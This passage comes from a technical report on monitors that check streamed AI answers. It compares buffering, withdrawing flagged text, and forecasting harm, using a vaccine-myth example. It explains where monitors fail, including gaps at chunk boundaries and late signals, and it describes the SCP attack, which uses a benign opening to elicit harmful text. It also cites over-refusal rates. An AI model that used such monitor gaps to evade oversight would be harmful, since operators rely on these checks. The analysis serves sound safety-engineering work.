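| 1 | 1–200 | The myth, with no refutation | 1–200 |
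| 2 | 151–400 | The myth and its refutation | 201–400 |

The second check can identify a refutation because its 50 tokens of context include the myth. But if the first check flags the myth, the service sends an error and ends the answer. The second check then never runs, so the context cannot reverse the first verdict.

The monitor could solve this by reading further than it releases. It could read tokens 1 to 200 but release only the first 150, holding the last 50 until the next check. It would then check every claim along with at least 50 tokens of the text that followed before releasing it, enough to cover a 40-token gap. The first text would appear just as soon, but there would be less of it.

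This is difficult because the monitor would have to judge the first 150 tokens in light of the next 50. A classifier that gives all 200 tokens a single score would still react to a myth at token 200, before the monitor had seen any correction. Monitors that score each token from the preceding text alone could not use the later tokens either, so designers would need to train a classifier to do so.

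A check with limited context can also miss a correction that came first. An answer might begin "All of the following claims are false" and then list ten myths over 400 tokens. If the second check starts at token 151, its input is a series of flat assertions with no sign that the answer rejects them. If it blocks them, the reader keeps the opening warning but loses half the list. SentGuard avoids this because every check covers the answer from the beginning.

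A buffer also doesn't fully prevent the outcome an operator most wants to avoid, which is leaving the reader with a myth and no correction. This happens when one check passes the myth and the next blocks the text that follows. With SentGuard's short chunks, it could happen if "mRNA vaccines change your DNA." scored 0.65 and adding "That is a claim many people have heard," raised the score to 0.75. It is less likely with long chunks, because the claim and its correction are usually in the same chunk. It can still happen if a boundary separates them and the second chunk contains something else that breaks a rule, because the block then removes the correction too.

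### What the wait costs

NVIDIA considers the time to the first token critical to how fast an application feels. At an ordinary speed of 40 tokens a second, a 200-token buffer leaves the screen blank for five seconds, which removes most of the benefit of streaming. A model that writes 160 tokens a second would cut the wait to 1.25 seconds, so faster models make long buffers easier to accept.

Holding back later chunks delays the reader much less. Two hundred tokens are about 150 words, which take more than half a minute to read at an ordinary pace of four words a second. At 40 tokens a second, the model generates the next chunk in five seconds. Someone who reads every word would notice only the first wait, although someone skimming might notice the others.

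Making only the first chunk short starts the answer sooner, but it is a poor choice when the answer opens with a myth, because the monitor would judge the myth before the correction arrived. An operator could instead instruct the model to begin with the denial, which removes the delay between the myth and its correction.

Developers also dislike the way buffered text appears. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a software toolkit, lists slow output "in big chunks" as a problem with Azure. It reports that users fixed this by switching to Microsoft's unbuffered mode. Some operators may therefore give up the protection for a smoother display. They could keep both by releasing the checked text a few words at a time, which would look like streaming after the first wait.

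More frequent checks also cost more. AWS charges for Bedrock's filter in units of 1,000 characters, rounds up partial units and counts each type of safeguard separately. A 5,000-character piece of code with three safeguards would use 300 units if checked every 50 characters, and 15 if checked every 1,000. Frequent checks can also exceed a customer's request limits. AWS describes a scenario in which 15 programmers start work at once and their code stalls midway because they hit these limits. In this case, longer chunks are cheaper and more accurate, and their only drawback is a longer wait.

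AWS often prefers to skip checks while code is being written and check the finished code before anyone saves or uses it. It argues that a draft poses little risk until it is used. The same reasoning applies to an answer that refutes a myth, but only if the draft stays hidden, because a reader can absorb the myth as soon as it appears.

Checking only at the end does waste computation, because the service generates all of a bad answer before discarding it. On five sets of test answers, SentGuard flagged unsafe answers after reading between 5% and 27% of their tokens on average. Stopping there saved between 64 and 451 tokens per answer.

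The wait before an answer starts is harder to accept in speech, because a voice assistant has no spinner to show and five seconds of silence can sound like a lost connection. But voice assistants also benefit most from a buffer, since they cannot take back a spoken sentence.

If the assistant writes text first and then reads it aloud, the problem occurs mostly at the start. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 200-token chunk lasts about a minute, which leaves plenty of time to check the next one. Systems that produce sound directly are harder to monitor. Yu and colleagues, who tested SentGuard only on text, point out that harmful content in audio may unfold continuously, with no explicit sentence boundaries where it could be checked. A monitor for such a system would need another way to divide the answer into chunks.

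### Holding text only when in doubt

Operators can limit long waits to certain users or topics. OpenAI already delays streaming only for users it considers risky, and an operator concerned about medical myths could delay only the answers to health questions.

A monitor could also check short chunks and release them quickly, but hold the text when a score is high instead of ending the answer. The model would keep writing into the hidden buffer, and the monitor would check again as each chunk arrived. If the score fell, the service would release the held text. If the score stayed high for, say, 60 more tokens, the service would stop the answer.

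In the vaccine example, the monitor would hold the reply at the first full stop, after 7 tokens. At the next check the score would drop to 0.60, below the alarm threshold, but releasing the text then would show the myth before its refutation. A lower threshold for release, such as 0.20, would keep the text hidden until token 35, when the score reached 0.05. At 40 tokens a second, the reader would wait an extra 0.7 seconds and then see the myth and its refutation together. Answers that never raised an alarm would stream as usual.

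Holding text back helps with these answers only if the monitor's score can fall when the correction arrives. HaloGuard 2.0 would still stop the answer, because its verdict can't be reversed. SentGuard could also fail to clear it, because one of its rules discourages labels from changing from unsafe back to safe. For weapons instructions, an operator should keep the verdict final, since a disclaimer after the instructions might otherwise lower the score enough to release them.

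## The case for showing text at once and withdrawing it if flagged

A buffer makes every reader wait so that the operator can catch a small number of bad answers. The operator can instead show each token as soon as the model writes it, run the monitor in the background, and withdraw the text if the monitor flags it. Most readers then get their answer without delay, and only those who receive a flagged answer notice the monitor.

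A rough calculation shows how much waiting readers avoid when text appears at once. If a buffer delays every answer by w seconds and the monitor flags a share f of answers, readers wait a combined w ÷ f seconds for each withdrawal the buffer prevents. With the five-second wait of a 200-token buffer and 1% of answers flagged, that is 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. At the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its weapons classifiers, it is nearly three hours. For most subjects, though not for weapons instructions, an operator could reasonably let readers briefly see a bad answer to avoid that much waiting.

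The calculation favours withdrawal much less when the buffer is short. SentGuard can show its first text after 0.29 seconds, so if 1% of answers are flagged, the combined wait is only 29 seconds per flagged answer. But SentGuard's short chunks often end before a correction arrives. Withdrawal allows a monitor to check a long stretch of the answer, including any correction, while the user is already reading, but it also means the user sees unchecked text.

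### Products that show unchecked text

Azure OpenAI offers an "Asynchronous Filter" as an alternative to its default buffer. Text reaches the application token by token while the filter runs separately. If the filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees that the violation signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 250 tokens, or six seconds of output at 40 tokens a second. In October 2024, Microsoft gave the same limit but offered the mode only as a preview for approved customers; it is now open to all customers. Microsoft suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, provided the application can remove text already shown.

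During the stream, the filter also reports how much text it has checked, as character positions. An application could use these positions to show unchecked text in grey and turn it black once it passes.

Microsoft's sample streams give an idea of the lag. When a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the flag covers 991 characters, so a reader could have seen most of them before the stream stopped. In another sample, a harmless answer about colour, the first report covers 154 characters. The refutation in the vaccine reply is clear within 90 characters, so a first check of 154 would include it. However, Microsoft doesn't promise a minimum, so developers can't rely on this.

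Azure's filters cover hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, attacks on the model, protected text and code, and personal information. Another filter is more relevant to false claims because it flags statements that do not match documents supplied with the question. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, it works only on streamed answers. An answer that states a myth before refuting it contains such a mismatch, so developers should test this filter on refutations before turning it on.

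NeMo Guardrails shows text before checking it unless the developer changes the setting. NVIDIA describes tokens reaching the reader as the model writes them, and leaves the application to handle objectionable text that has already been sent. In NVIDIA's configuration guide, however, the toolkit collects a full chunk, sends it and then checks it. If the guide is right, a reader would still wait five seconds for the first 200 tokens, and showing text first would save only the time the check takes. The guide's "Low-Latency" example cuts the chunk to 50 tokens. By the formula in the previous section, this raises the chance of a check inside a 40-token correction gap from 20% to 80%.

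Bedrock's asynchronous mode also sends each chunk immediately. When the filter finds a problem, AWS blocks the chunks that follow, but the earlier ones stay on the screen. The streaming option in OpenAI's Guardrails library checks the user's input first and then shows the answer while the output checks run. OpenAI recommends it only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs* instructs developers to respond to a flag by stopping the model immediately and either withdrawing the harmful text already on display or replacing it with a preset reply. The application sends the answer for checking in batches of N characters, or sends the latest N characters each time X new ones appear. The guide describes checking each segment before the reader sees it, but a harmful passage can span two segments, so text that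 passed one check may still need to be removed after the next.

### How much the reader sees before the signal

Models usually write much faster than people read, so a monitor can flag a false claim before the reader reaches it. Suppose the claim appears 300 words into an answer. At 40 tokens a second, the model writes it after 10 seconds, and a filter with Azure's limit would flag it within about six more seconds. Someone reading from the top at four words a second would take 75 seconds to get there. That leaves the application about a minute to remove the claim, although someone who skims ahead might still see it.

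The monitor has no such lead when the claim comes at the start of the answer. A reader finishes "mRNA vaccines change your DNA" in little more than a second, so a signal that takes six seconds comes too late to stop them from reading it.

A slow signal can still help when the monitor flags a refuting answer by mistake. If the model writes v tokens a second and the stream stops d seconds after the end of the false claim, the reader receives another v × d tokens. If v × d is smaller than the correction gap, the reader sees the false claim without its correction.

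| Time from the end of the claim to the stop | Further tokens at 40 a second | Is a refutation 16 tokens later on screen? | Is a refutation 40 tokens later on screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 ms (one SentGuard check) | 1–2 | No | No |
| 100 ms (upper limit of Alibaba Cloud's fast service) | 4 | No | No |
| 500 ms | 20 | Yes | No |
| 6.25 s (Azure's approximate limit) | 250 | Yes | Yes |

These times leave out network delay. In this mode, a fast monitor that judges the claim alone does the most damage to an answer that goes on to refute the claim, whereas a slow monitor does the most damage when the answer gives weapons instructions. The fault in Anthropic's testing could let through 128 extra tokens, and Azure's limit allows about twice that.

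A slow signal can give the correction time to appear on the screen before the answer is flagged. If the application then responds to the flag by deleting the whole answer, that benefit is lost because the correction disappears with the claim.

### After the monitor raises a flag

The service stops the model and sends the application a signal. Azure ends the stream with the finish reason "content_filter", and NeMo Guardrails sends an error object with the code "content_blocked". The application itself has to withdraw the text already on the reader's screen, and it has several copies of the text to deal with.

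An application can leave the flagged text on the screen, delete it or replace it. Removing just the false sentence may be difficult. Microsoft describes its filter's character positions as coarse, and the stretch in the song example is 991 characters long. Deleting that much text could also delete a correction.

The saved conversation affects later answers because chat applications generally send earlier turns back to the model with each new question. If the application deletes the myth from the screen but keeps it in this record, the model may refer to a sentence that the reader can't see. If it deletes the myth from the record but leaves it on the screen, the reader may ask "Is that really true?" and the model won't have the sentence that "that" refers to.

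Operators also need to keep a copy of the withdrawn text in their logs. Without it, nobody can tell whether the monitor stopped an answer by mistake. If the text contains personal data or weapons instructions, operators would have to restrict who can read the copy.

Speech is the hardest case. A voice assistant that writes text first can discard audio it has not yet played, but at 150 words a minute it would speak about 15 words during Azure's six seconds. The vaccine myth is only five words long, and once it has been spoken, the assistant can only correct itself aloud.

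### Refusals in the Claude API

Anthropic documents these decisions in unusual detail for developers who use its Claude API. Since the Claude 4 models, classifiers have been able to stop a streamed answer partway through. *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the application then receives the text written so far, the stop reason "refusal", and a field that gives a category and an explanation. The API returns all this as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss these refusals.

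Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five refusal categories. Four cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The fifth, "general_harms", covers other areas of Anthropic's usage policy. No category is for false claims, so the vaccine reply would trigger this kind of refusal only if a classifier treated it as one of the listed harms.

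An earlier Chinese version of Anthropic's streaming guide, *串流拒絕* ("Streaming refusals"), warned that the response contained no message for the reader. In the current version, the response includes an explanation that an application can display, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." But the explanation can be empty, so developers still need a message of their own.

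Anthropic generally advises treating the partial answer as incomplete and discarding it. The application must also remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the history. Otherwise the refusals continue. After a false stop, a reader who asked a reasonable question may therefore have to ask it differently.

Developers can avoid this by having the API pass the request to another Claude model. They can name up to three such "fallback" models or let Anthropic choose. If Anthropic has no recommendation for the category, the refusal stands.

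The reader then keeps the false sentence only if the answer is streamed. In that case, the text already sent stays valid, the second model continues from it, and a marker in the stream shows where the second model took over. Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the second model starts from the question.

If the second model took over at the first full stop of the vaccine reply, it would receive "mRNA vaccines change your DNA." as the start of its own answer. A well-informed model might continue with "That is a common claim, but it is false", and the reader would get the correction after a short pause. But the model might also treat the sentence as true and build on it. Starting again from the question removes that risk but requires withdrawing text the reader has already seen.

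Anthropic instructs developers to keep both models' text in the conversation, so the myth stays in the record after the handover. For about an hour, the API may send further requests directly to the second model if they have fallback enabled. The developer pays for both models' text.

### Errors in the middle of an OpenAI stream

OpenAI can interrupt a streamed answer with an error called "cyber_policy", according to its guide *Cybersecurity checks*. This can happen to some organisations with "zero data retention", whose content OpenAI does not store. For other customers, the guide describes a slower response, in which OpenAI temporarily removes access to a model once suspicious activity passes a threshold.

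An application that uses both companies' models therefore needs one routine to read the stop reason of an apparently successful Claude response and another to catch OpenAI's error. If it looked only for errors, it would miss Claude's refusals and show the reader a partial answer without marking it as partial.

OpenAI's *Streaming events* also lists signals for failed answers, incomplete answers, and refusal text. These signals indicate how the answer ended, but any text on the screen stays there until the application removes it.

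### What the vaccine reader would see

Suppose an operator's own monitor flags the vaccine reply at its first full stop, and the signal arrives before the refutation. The application has five main options:

| What the application does | What the reader is left with |
|---|---|
| Leaves the text and adds nothing | "mRNA vaccines change your DNA.", which looks like a complete answer |
| Leaves the text and adds a notice | The myth and a warning |
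| Deletes the text | A blank space where the myth briefly appeared |
| Substitutes a stock reply | A refusal or a prepared statement |
| Substitutes a fresh answer | Probably a correct answer, a second or two later |

If a developer writes no code to handle the moderation signal, the default is the worst outcome, in which the false claim stays on screen without its correction. Because the claim ends with a full stop, the answer doesn't look cut off.

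A notice helps only if it is specific. "A safety filter stopped this response" could suggest that the rest of the answer was dangerous and the opening sentence was fine. "We stopped this response because it may contain false medical information" comes close to correcting the myth. But the same notice would cast doubt on a true statement if the monitor flagged one by mistake.

Deleting the myth prevents the reader from copying it or reading it again, but leaves the question unanswered. An unexplained deletion could also make a suspicious reader think the service was hiding something true. A later section covers what people remember of a deleted claim.

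A stock reply can correct a well-known myth instead of refusing to answer. For example, the operator could prepare a short statement that mRNA vaccines do not change DNA, with the reason and a link to a health authority. This is practical for a few dozen common myths but not for every false claim a model might mention.

Replacing the withdrawn answer with a new one serves the reader best, provided the monitor doesn't stop that one too. The same model could easily state the false claim first again, so the application should instruct it to begin by denying the claim. Anthropic warns that sending a refused request back to the same model usually brings another refusal, and recommends using a different model.

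### Chatbots that stopped or deleted answers in public

In late 2024, ChatGPT users found that it would stop with an error when it was about to write certain people's names, the best known being "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake. Users saw no apparent reason for the error, and many speculated about what the company was hiding.

In January 2025, users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek watched it begin to answer politically sensitive questions about China, then delete the text and replace it with a message that the subject was beyond its scope. Some users had already read or recorded the deleted text, and the deletion drew attention to it. Neither case involved correcting a false claim, but both suggest that readers notice a visible intervention and look for a motive.

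By 2026, Anthropic's consumer apps handled blocked requests more openly. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, the app by default reruns it on one of Anthropic's Opus models, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that if users turn this off, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose another model. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic calls the safeguards intentionally broad and says it is working to reduce false positives. The notice and the new answer make false positives less disruptive for the reader.

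### Models that discard their own text

Researchers have trained some models to mark passages of their own answers for removal, so that the model, rather than an outside monitor, triggers the withdrawal.

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that detects it has begun an unsafe answer writes a reset token and starts again. The system removes the abandoned text from the final output but keeps it in the model's context, where it can help the model write a safer answer. The researchers allow one reset per answer and report that answers written after a reset are almost always safe. An earlier design by Cundy and Ermon (2023) used a backspace token, which removed the preceding token and could occur any number of times.

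Restarting an answer several pages long is wasteful when only one phrase is faulty. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes BSAFE, a method that returns to any point in the answer and replaces the faulty passage. An operator can turn BSAFE off for particular rules or adjust how easily it triggers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) aims to make backtracking more efficient by having the model name the type of violation and then state how many tokens to step back. The researchers also found that a model trained on data generated with the earlier BSAFE method did significantly worse on the LMSYS benchmark than a standard instruction-tuned model, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.0.

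Stepping back would work well in the version of the vaccine reply where the model makes the error itself. The model would discard the seven tokens of the false sentence and write "mRNA vaccines do not change your DNA." In the version where the false sentence introduces a refutation, the model should leave it alone. The model may be able to tell these cases apart better than an outside monitor can, because its internal computations may already reflect what it is about to write. But the three projects trained models to catch safety violations, and a model that treats a myth as true has no basis for resetting.

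If the service streams the text, a reset also doesn't stop the reader from seeing the discarded words unless the application holds them in a buffer. Without a buffer, the application must delete them from the screen when the reset token arrives. The step-back count at least identifies exactly how much to delete, which Azure's character positions do not.

### What deletion cannot reach

Yu and colleagues release only checked text because they believe released text can't be taken back. An application can clear its own screen, but by then the reader may have copied a sentence or taken a screenshot, a phone may have shown the opening words in a notification, and another program may have received the text and acted on it.

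Two companies that offer unbuffered modes accept that removing text after showing it does not provide the same protection as checking it first. AWS does not support masking sensitive information, such as personal details, in Bedrock's asynchronous mode. Microsoft warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims, may not cover copyrighted text that its filter flags late.

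The objection is weaker for false claims than for a home address or a weapon recipe, because the application can still add a correction. An operator who shows text at once should therefore handle flags for false claims differently from flags for private or dangerous information.

A flag for a false claim need not stop the model. Once the myth is on the screen, stopping the model prevents it from correcting the myth itself. The operator could let the answer finish, check it again, and add a correction or replace the text only if the answer has not refuted the myth. For the average 160-token answer in SentGuard's tests, this second check would come within about four seconds. For longer answers, the operator could set a limit of, say, 250 tokens after the claim, which would leave a myth uncorrected for about six seconds if the answer defended it.

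## The case for judging an answer by where it is heading

An answer that opens with a myth may go on to refute or defend it, so supporters of forecasting argue that a monitor shouldn't judge the opening alone. In their view, the finished answer is what matters to the reader, so the monitor should use the question and the text so far to estimate how that answer will turn out, and stop the model only if the estimated risk is high.

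Kavumba and colleagues contrast this with boundary detection, which Qwen3Guard-Stream uses to find the first token at which the text already written is unsafe. A boundary detector may pass their example, "To build a bomb, first you must", because it contains no instructions yet, but a forecasting monitor should give it a high score if most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful. A boundary detector may stop a refuting answer because it already contains a false statement, but a forecasting monitor should let it run if most ways of finishing it are harmless.

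### How StreamGuard learns to forecast

Kavumba and colleagues built a monitor called StreamGuard on this principle. They define the risk of a prefix as the average harmfulness of the answers it could plausibly turn into:

V(x, y) = E[J(x, y + z)]

Here x is the question, y is the prefix and z is one possible continuation. The judge J scores the completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and E is the average over all the continuations a language model might plausibly write.

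Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers estimate it from a sample:

1. They take a prefix from an answer in their training data.
2. Four openly available models each write four continuations, 16 in all. Two of the models are versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion.
3. The judge, a Qwen3Guard classifier for complete answers, scores each of the 16 results. It runs in strict mode, which counts "controversial" answers as unsafe.
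4. The average of the 16 scores becomes the training target for that prefix.

Qwen3Guard's designers also sample continuations, but only to help find the token where the label switches to unsafe. StreamGuard uses the average itself as its target.

The monitor then learns to predict the target, v, from the question and the prefix. If it predicts p, the loss is

−[v × log(p) + (1 − v) × log(1 − p)],

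which is smallest when p equals v. With a target of 0.0625, a prediction of 0.0625 costs 0.23 and a prediction of 0.875 costs 1.96. At the last token nothing is left to forecast, so the target there is the label of the whole answer, 0 or 1.

Generating the training data by sampling takes a lot of computation. A 160-token answer would need more than 2,500 continuations if every prefix had its own sample. The researchers reduce the computation for long answers by sampling densely at the start and more sparsely later. A version with targets for the first 64 tokens and every fourth token after that would need about 1,400 continuations for the same answer, and it performed as well as the main version.

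This sampling does not happen when the monitor is in use. StreamGuard reads each new token and produces a score in 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, depending on its size. It flags an answer when the score passes 0.5 for two tokens in a row.

### The vaccine reply with 16 continuations

Suppose someone asks "Do mRNA vaccines change your DNA?" and the first sentence of the model's answer is the false claim that they do. Of 16 sampled continuations, 15 refute the claim and one endorses it. If the judge scores each refutation 0 and the endorsement 1, the monitor's training target is the average, 1/16 or 0.0625, and the monitor learns to let the answer continue.

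If the person had instead asked for a post warning parents against the vaccines, the same first sentence might lead to 14 endorsements and two corrections. The target would then be 14/16, or 0.875, and the monitor would learn to stop the answer.

Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations endorsed the myth, the target would fall between 0.31 and 0.69 about nine times in ten. But the monitor learns from many similar prefixes, so these errors should partly cancel out.

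Wording can change the forecast well before any refutation appears. Take a more open question, such as "What do people say about mRNA vaccines?", and three possible openings, with invented but plausible counts:

| Text so far | Continuations that endorse a false claim | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Some people say that | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |
| A common myth is that | 1 of 16 | 0.0625 |
| What doctors won't tell you is that | 14 of 16 | 0.875 |

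None of these openings states the myth yet. If the model continues the second one with "mRNA vaccines change your DNA", the word "myth" should keep the forecast low until the model refutes the claim. The target is above zero because the same opening could introduce a falsehood, as in "A common myth is that mRNA vaccines are safe."

StreamGuard's published training does not directly cover answers that state a false claim before correcting it. Kavumba and colleagues sampled continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe answers in their data came from such prompts. "Do mRNA vaccines change your DNA?" is a harmless question, so every prefix of an answer to it would presumably count as safe. A monitor trained this way might let through both a refutation of the myth and a defence of it, because the question looks harmless. An operator who wanted forecasts about false claims would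 have to sample continuations for ordinary questions too, and use a judge whose rules cover such claims.

### A score that can fall

The predicted risk can fall as well as rise during an answer. When the model makes the error itself, the risk may be high after the first sentence, but it should drop as soon as the model writes "Correction:", because nearly every continuation from there retracts the claim.

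Some other monitors are designed to discourage such a drop. *Kelp* (2025) describes a monitor trained on the assumption that answers go from benign to harmful, and that later tokens should not return an unsafe prefix to safe. *PGuard* (2026) treats persistent scores as a strength. More than 95% of the answers flagged by its smoothed versions kept a score above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row. A score that stayed high for that long would outlast the 16-token correction gap in the vaccine reply.

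Some evidence suggests that monitors gain little from assuming that their scores should never drop as an answer continues. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes its monitor during training whenever the score drops from one token to the next. Adding the penalty changed F1 in streaming use from 93.58% to 93.57%.

The choice of training targets mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the whole answer, the monitor wrongly flagged 137 acceptable answers and missed 10 harmful ones. They then gradually replaced the labels in harmful answers with targets that rose where the monitor's earlier scores had risen. False positives fell to 38, but misses rose to 31. This supports the premise, shared by StreamGuard, that the harmless beginning of a harmful answer needs its own target.

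### StreamGuard against a boundary detector

Kavumba and colleagues compared the largest version of StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B-strict, a boundary detector of the same size:

| Measure | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on 813 unsafe answers | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| Flagged by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Flagged later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never flagged | 4.9% | 7.9% |
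| Benign XSTest answers flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

All 813 answers in the set are unsafe, so every flag is correct and a monitor's F1 score depends only on how many answers it misses. StreamGuard missed about 40 and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64.

That is a real improvement, but the test requires little forecasting. In 91% of the answers, the opening sentence is already unsafe, so there is hardly any harmless text to forecast from. A flag also counts as on time no matter how early it comes, so a monitor that stopped every answer at its second token would score 100%.

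The benign XSTest answers would expose such a monitor, because they are acceptable but share vocabulary with unsafe requests. StreamGuard's gain here is only 0.1 percentage points. The set appears to contain 368 benign answers, so that is less than half an answer. (*WildGuard* (2024), which introduced the set, lists 368 harmful answers and 78 benign ones, but the labels seem to be swapped. A rate of 4.6% matches 17 of 368 answers but no whole number out of 78, and Lenin and colleagues also describe the set as mostly safe.) Smaller versions gave mixed results. The 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard flagged 6.0% of the benign answers, against 4.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, while the smallest StreamGuard in the comparison did better than its rival, at 6.3% against 7.1%.

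StreamGuard therefore catches more harmful answers with about as many false alarms. On these figures, an operator mainly worried about wrongly stopping answers has little reason to prefer it.

The way the researchers combine the 16 scores makes a larger difference. They tried several rules, which would treat the two vaccine samples very differently:

| Rule for combining scores | Target if 1 of 16 endorses the myth | Target if 14 of 16 do | Unsafe answers missed | Benign XSTest answers flagged |
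|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0625 | 0.875 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Highest score | 1 | 1 | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Taking the highest score means that one bad continuation is enough to flag the prefix. That might suit a service worried about weapons, but it would train the monitor to stop the vaccine reply even when 15 of 16 continuations refute the myth.

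### Using a forecast to cancel a stop

Wang and colleagues use forecasting to check an alarm. In FreoStream, a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token as usual. When it flags a token as unsafe, a second copy of the model with extra training summarizes how the answer will probably continue, reasons about that summary together with the answer so far, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

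FreoStream's forecasting step reduced false alarms. On four benchmarks of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the average over-refusal rate was 28.4% for the original monitor and 7.2% for FreoStream. Without the forecasting step it was 28.7%, so the forecast accounts for the improvement. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with the forecast (12.5%) than without it (12.0%). When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4%.

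FreoStream's tests differ from StreamGuard's, and the original monitor had much more room to improve. But FreoStream's design is also a reason to expect fewer false stops. A mistaken forecast in StreamGuard can stop a good answer, whereas one in FreoStream can only fail to prevent a false stop or let a bad answer continue.

The second check is slow because the verifier can write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning while the answer continues. The delay gives a refutation time to appear, but it also lets the user see more of a dangerous answer.

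Wang and colleagues' training data may also make forecasting look easier than it is. GPT-4o wrote the example forecasts, and the researchers discarded those that didn't match how the answer continued. The verifier therefore learned mainly from predictable answers. In one case the researchers present as a success, the verifier cleared a step-by-step guide to a hypothetical fraud because the request described the scenario as educational. An attacker could describe a real fraud the same way.

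### Where forecasts go wrong

A forecast covers the many ways an answer could continue, but the reader gets only one of them. Even if a 0.875 probability that the myth will go uncorrected is exactly right, one in eight answers stopped at that point would have corrected it. Training the forecaster better cannot remove this error, because the answering model has not yet generated the words that determine whether it corrects the myth.

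The operator can, however, choose a threshold that reflects the cost of each mistake. If letting a bad answer continue is h times as costly as stopping a good one, the monitor should stop the answer when its estimate exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + h).

StreamGuard's default threshold of 0.5 weights the two mistakes equally. For weapons instructions, letting a harmful answer continue might be 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, which gives a threshold of 0.01. For a myth already on the screen, stopping a refutation might be four times as bad as letting a defence continue, which gives a threshold of 0.8. Supporters can add that the monitor makes a new forecast at every token, so an operator who sets a high threshold can still stop the answer once its direction is clear.

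The sampled models may also behave differently from the model being monitored. Suppose the smaller Llama model endorses the myth in all four of its continuations and the other three models always refute it. The target is then 0.25, which is far too low for a service that runs the smaller Llama and too high for one that runs any of the others. Kavumba and colleagues found that StreamGuard flagged 93.8% of unsafe answers on time with continuations from the smaller Llama alone, against 85.9% with continuations from the smaller Qwen alone. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones probably correct common myths more often, so targets based on the old models could make a monitor too quick to stop the new ones.

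An operator can fix this by sampling from the model it runs, but would have to repeat the work whenever that model changed. It could also read the model's internal activations, as Cunningham and colleagues do to predict the harmfulness of a whole exchange from part of it. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that activations on the prompt alone can indicate whether a model will refuse a question or whether an attack on it will succeed. The predictions were less reliable for longer outputs, which is a drawback for a health answer several paragraphs long.

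StreamGuard also learns its judge's errors. If the judge scored eight of the 15 vaccine refutations as harmful because they repeat the myth, the target would rise from 0.0625 to 9/16, or 0.5625, and the monitor would learn to stop the reply. Sampling more continuations would not help, since the judge would repeat the mistake. Judging a complete answer is easier than judging a prefix, but still error-prone. Across six benchmarks, the Qwen3Guard classifier for complete answers averaged an F1 of 83.6%, and StreamGuard reached 81.9% while reading token by token. StreamGuard's score is already close to its judge's, so improving the judge may now help more than improving the forecaster.

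Ordinary users would probably mind most that a forecasting monitor can stop an answer before it says anything objectionable. If it stops an answer at "To build a bomb, first you must", the log contains no instructions, and a reviewer can't tell whether the stop was a mistake without letting the model finish. Fang and colleagues call a stop before the first unsafe token premature, while Kavumba and colleagues count it as on time.

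The advantage of stopping a false claim early is that the reader never sees the myth. But the earlier the forecast, the more it depends on the question, and prompt checks are poor predictors of what a model will write. *PGuard* reports that, of the unsafe answers its monitor detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the text. In a 160-token answer, that is 16 tokens, often too few to state a myth and reject it.

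### Answers that begin acceptably and turn harmful

Forecasting helps most clearly when the harmful part of an answer comes second. In the poaching example from Li and colleagues, the guide comes after a condemnation and the words "However, for those who are determined to pursue this criminal activity".

After the opening condemnation, perhaps one in 16 continuations would be harmful, so the forecast would be 0.0625. By the end of the "However" clause, 15 of 16 might be harmful, which raises the forecast to 0.94. A forecasting monitor could stop the answer there, before the first instruction, while a boundary detector may not trigger until some of the guide is on the screen.

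An answer can start with a true claim and then endorse a false one. It might begin, "Health agencies say that mRNA vaccines do not change your DNA. However, leaked documents prove that they do." The first sentence is true and should get a low score. The forecast that the answer will endorse the myth should rise at "leaked documents", before the answer does so. If an answer states the myth first and "However" introduces a correction, the forecast should fall.

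Attackers can exploit a harmless opening. Wang and colleagues describe a method called SCP that first gets a model to write benign text and then uses that text to draw out a harmful continuation. The early forecast of harm would probably be low, so the monitor has to keep checking until the answer ends.

Published tests contain few answers that turn harmful late. In StreamGuard's timing test, at most 9% of the 813 unsafe answers, or about 73, become unsafe after the opening sentence. A monitor could miss all of these and still catch 91% of the unsafe answers. Li and colleagues' monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers in its test within the first 10% of their tokens, and more than 80% within the first 30%.

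## Whether rules and classifiers can tell a refutation from the claim it refutes

Holding back the vaccine reply until the correction arrives does not help if the classifier then flags the completed text because it contains the myth. A forecasting monitor has the same weakness because it learns from a judge's scores of finished answers. Any approach to monitoring false claims needs rules that permit refutations and a classifier that can recognise them.

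### How safety rules treat false claims

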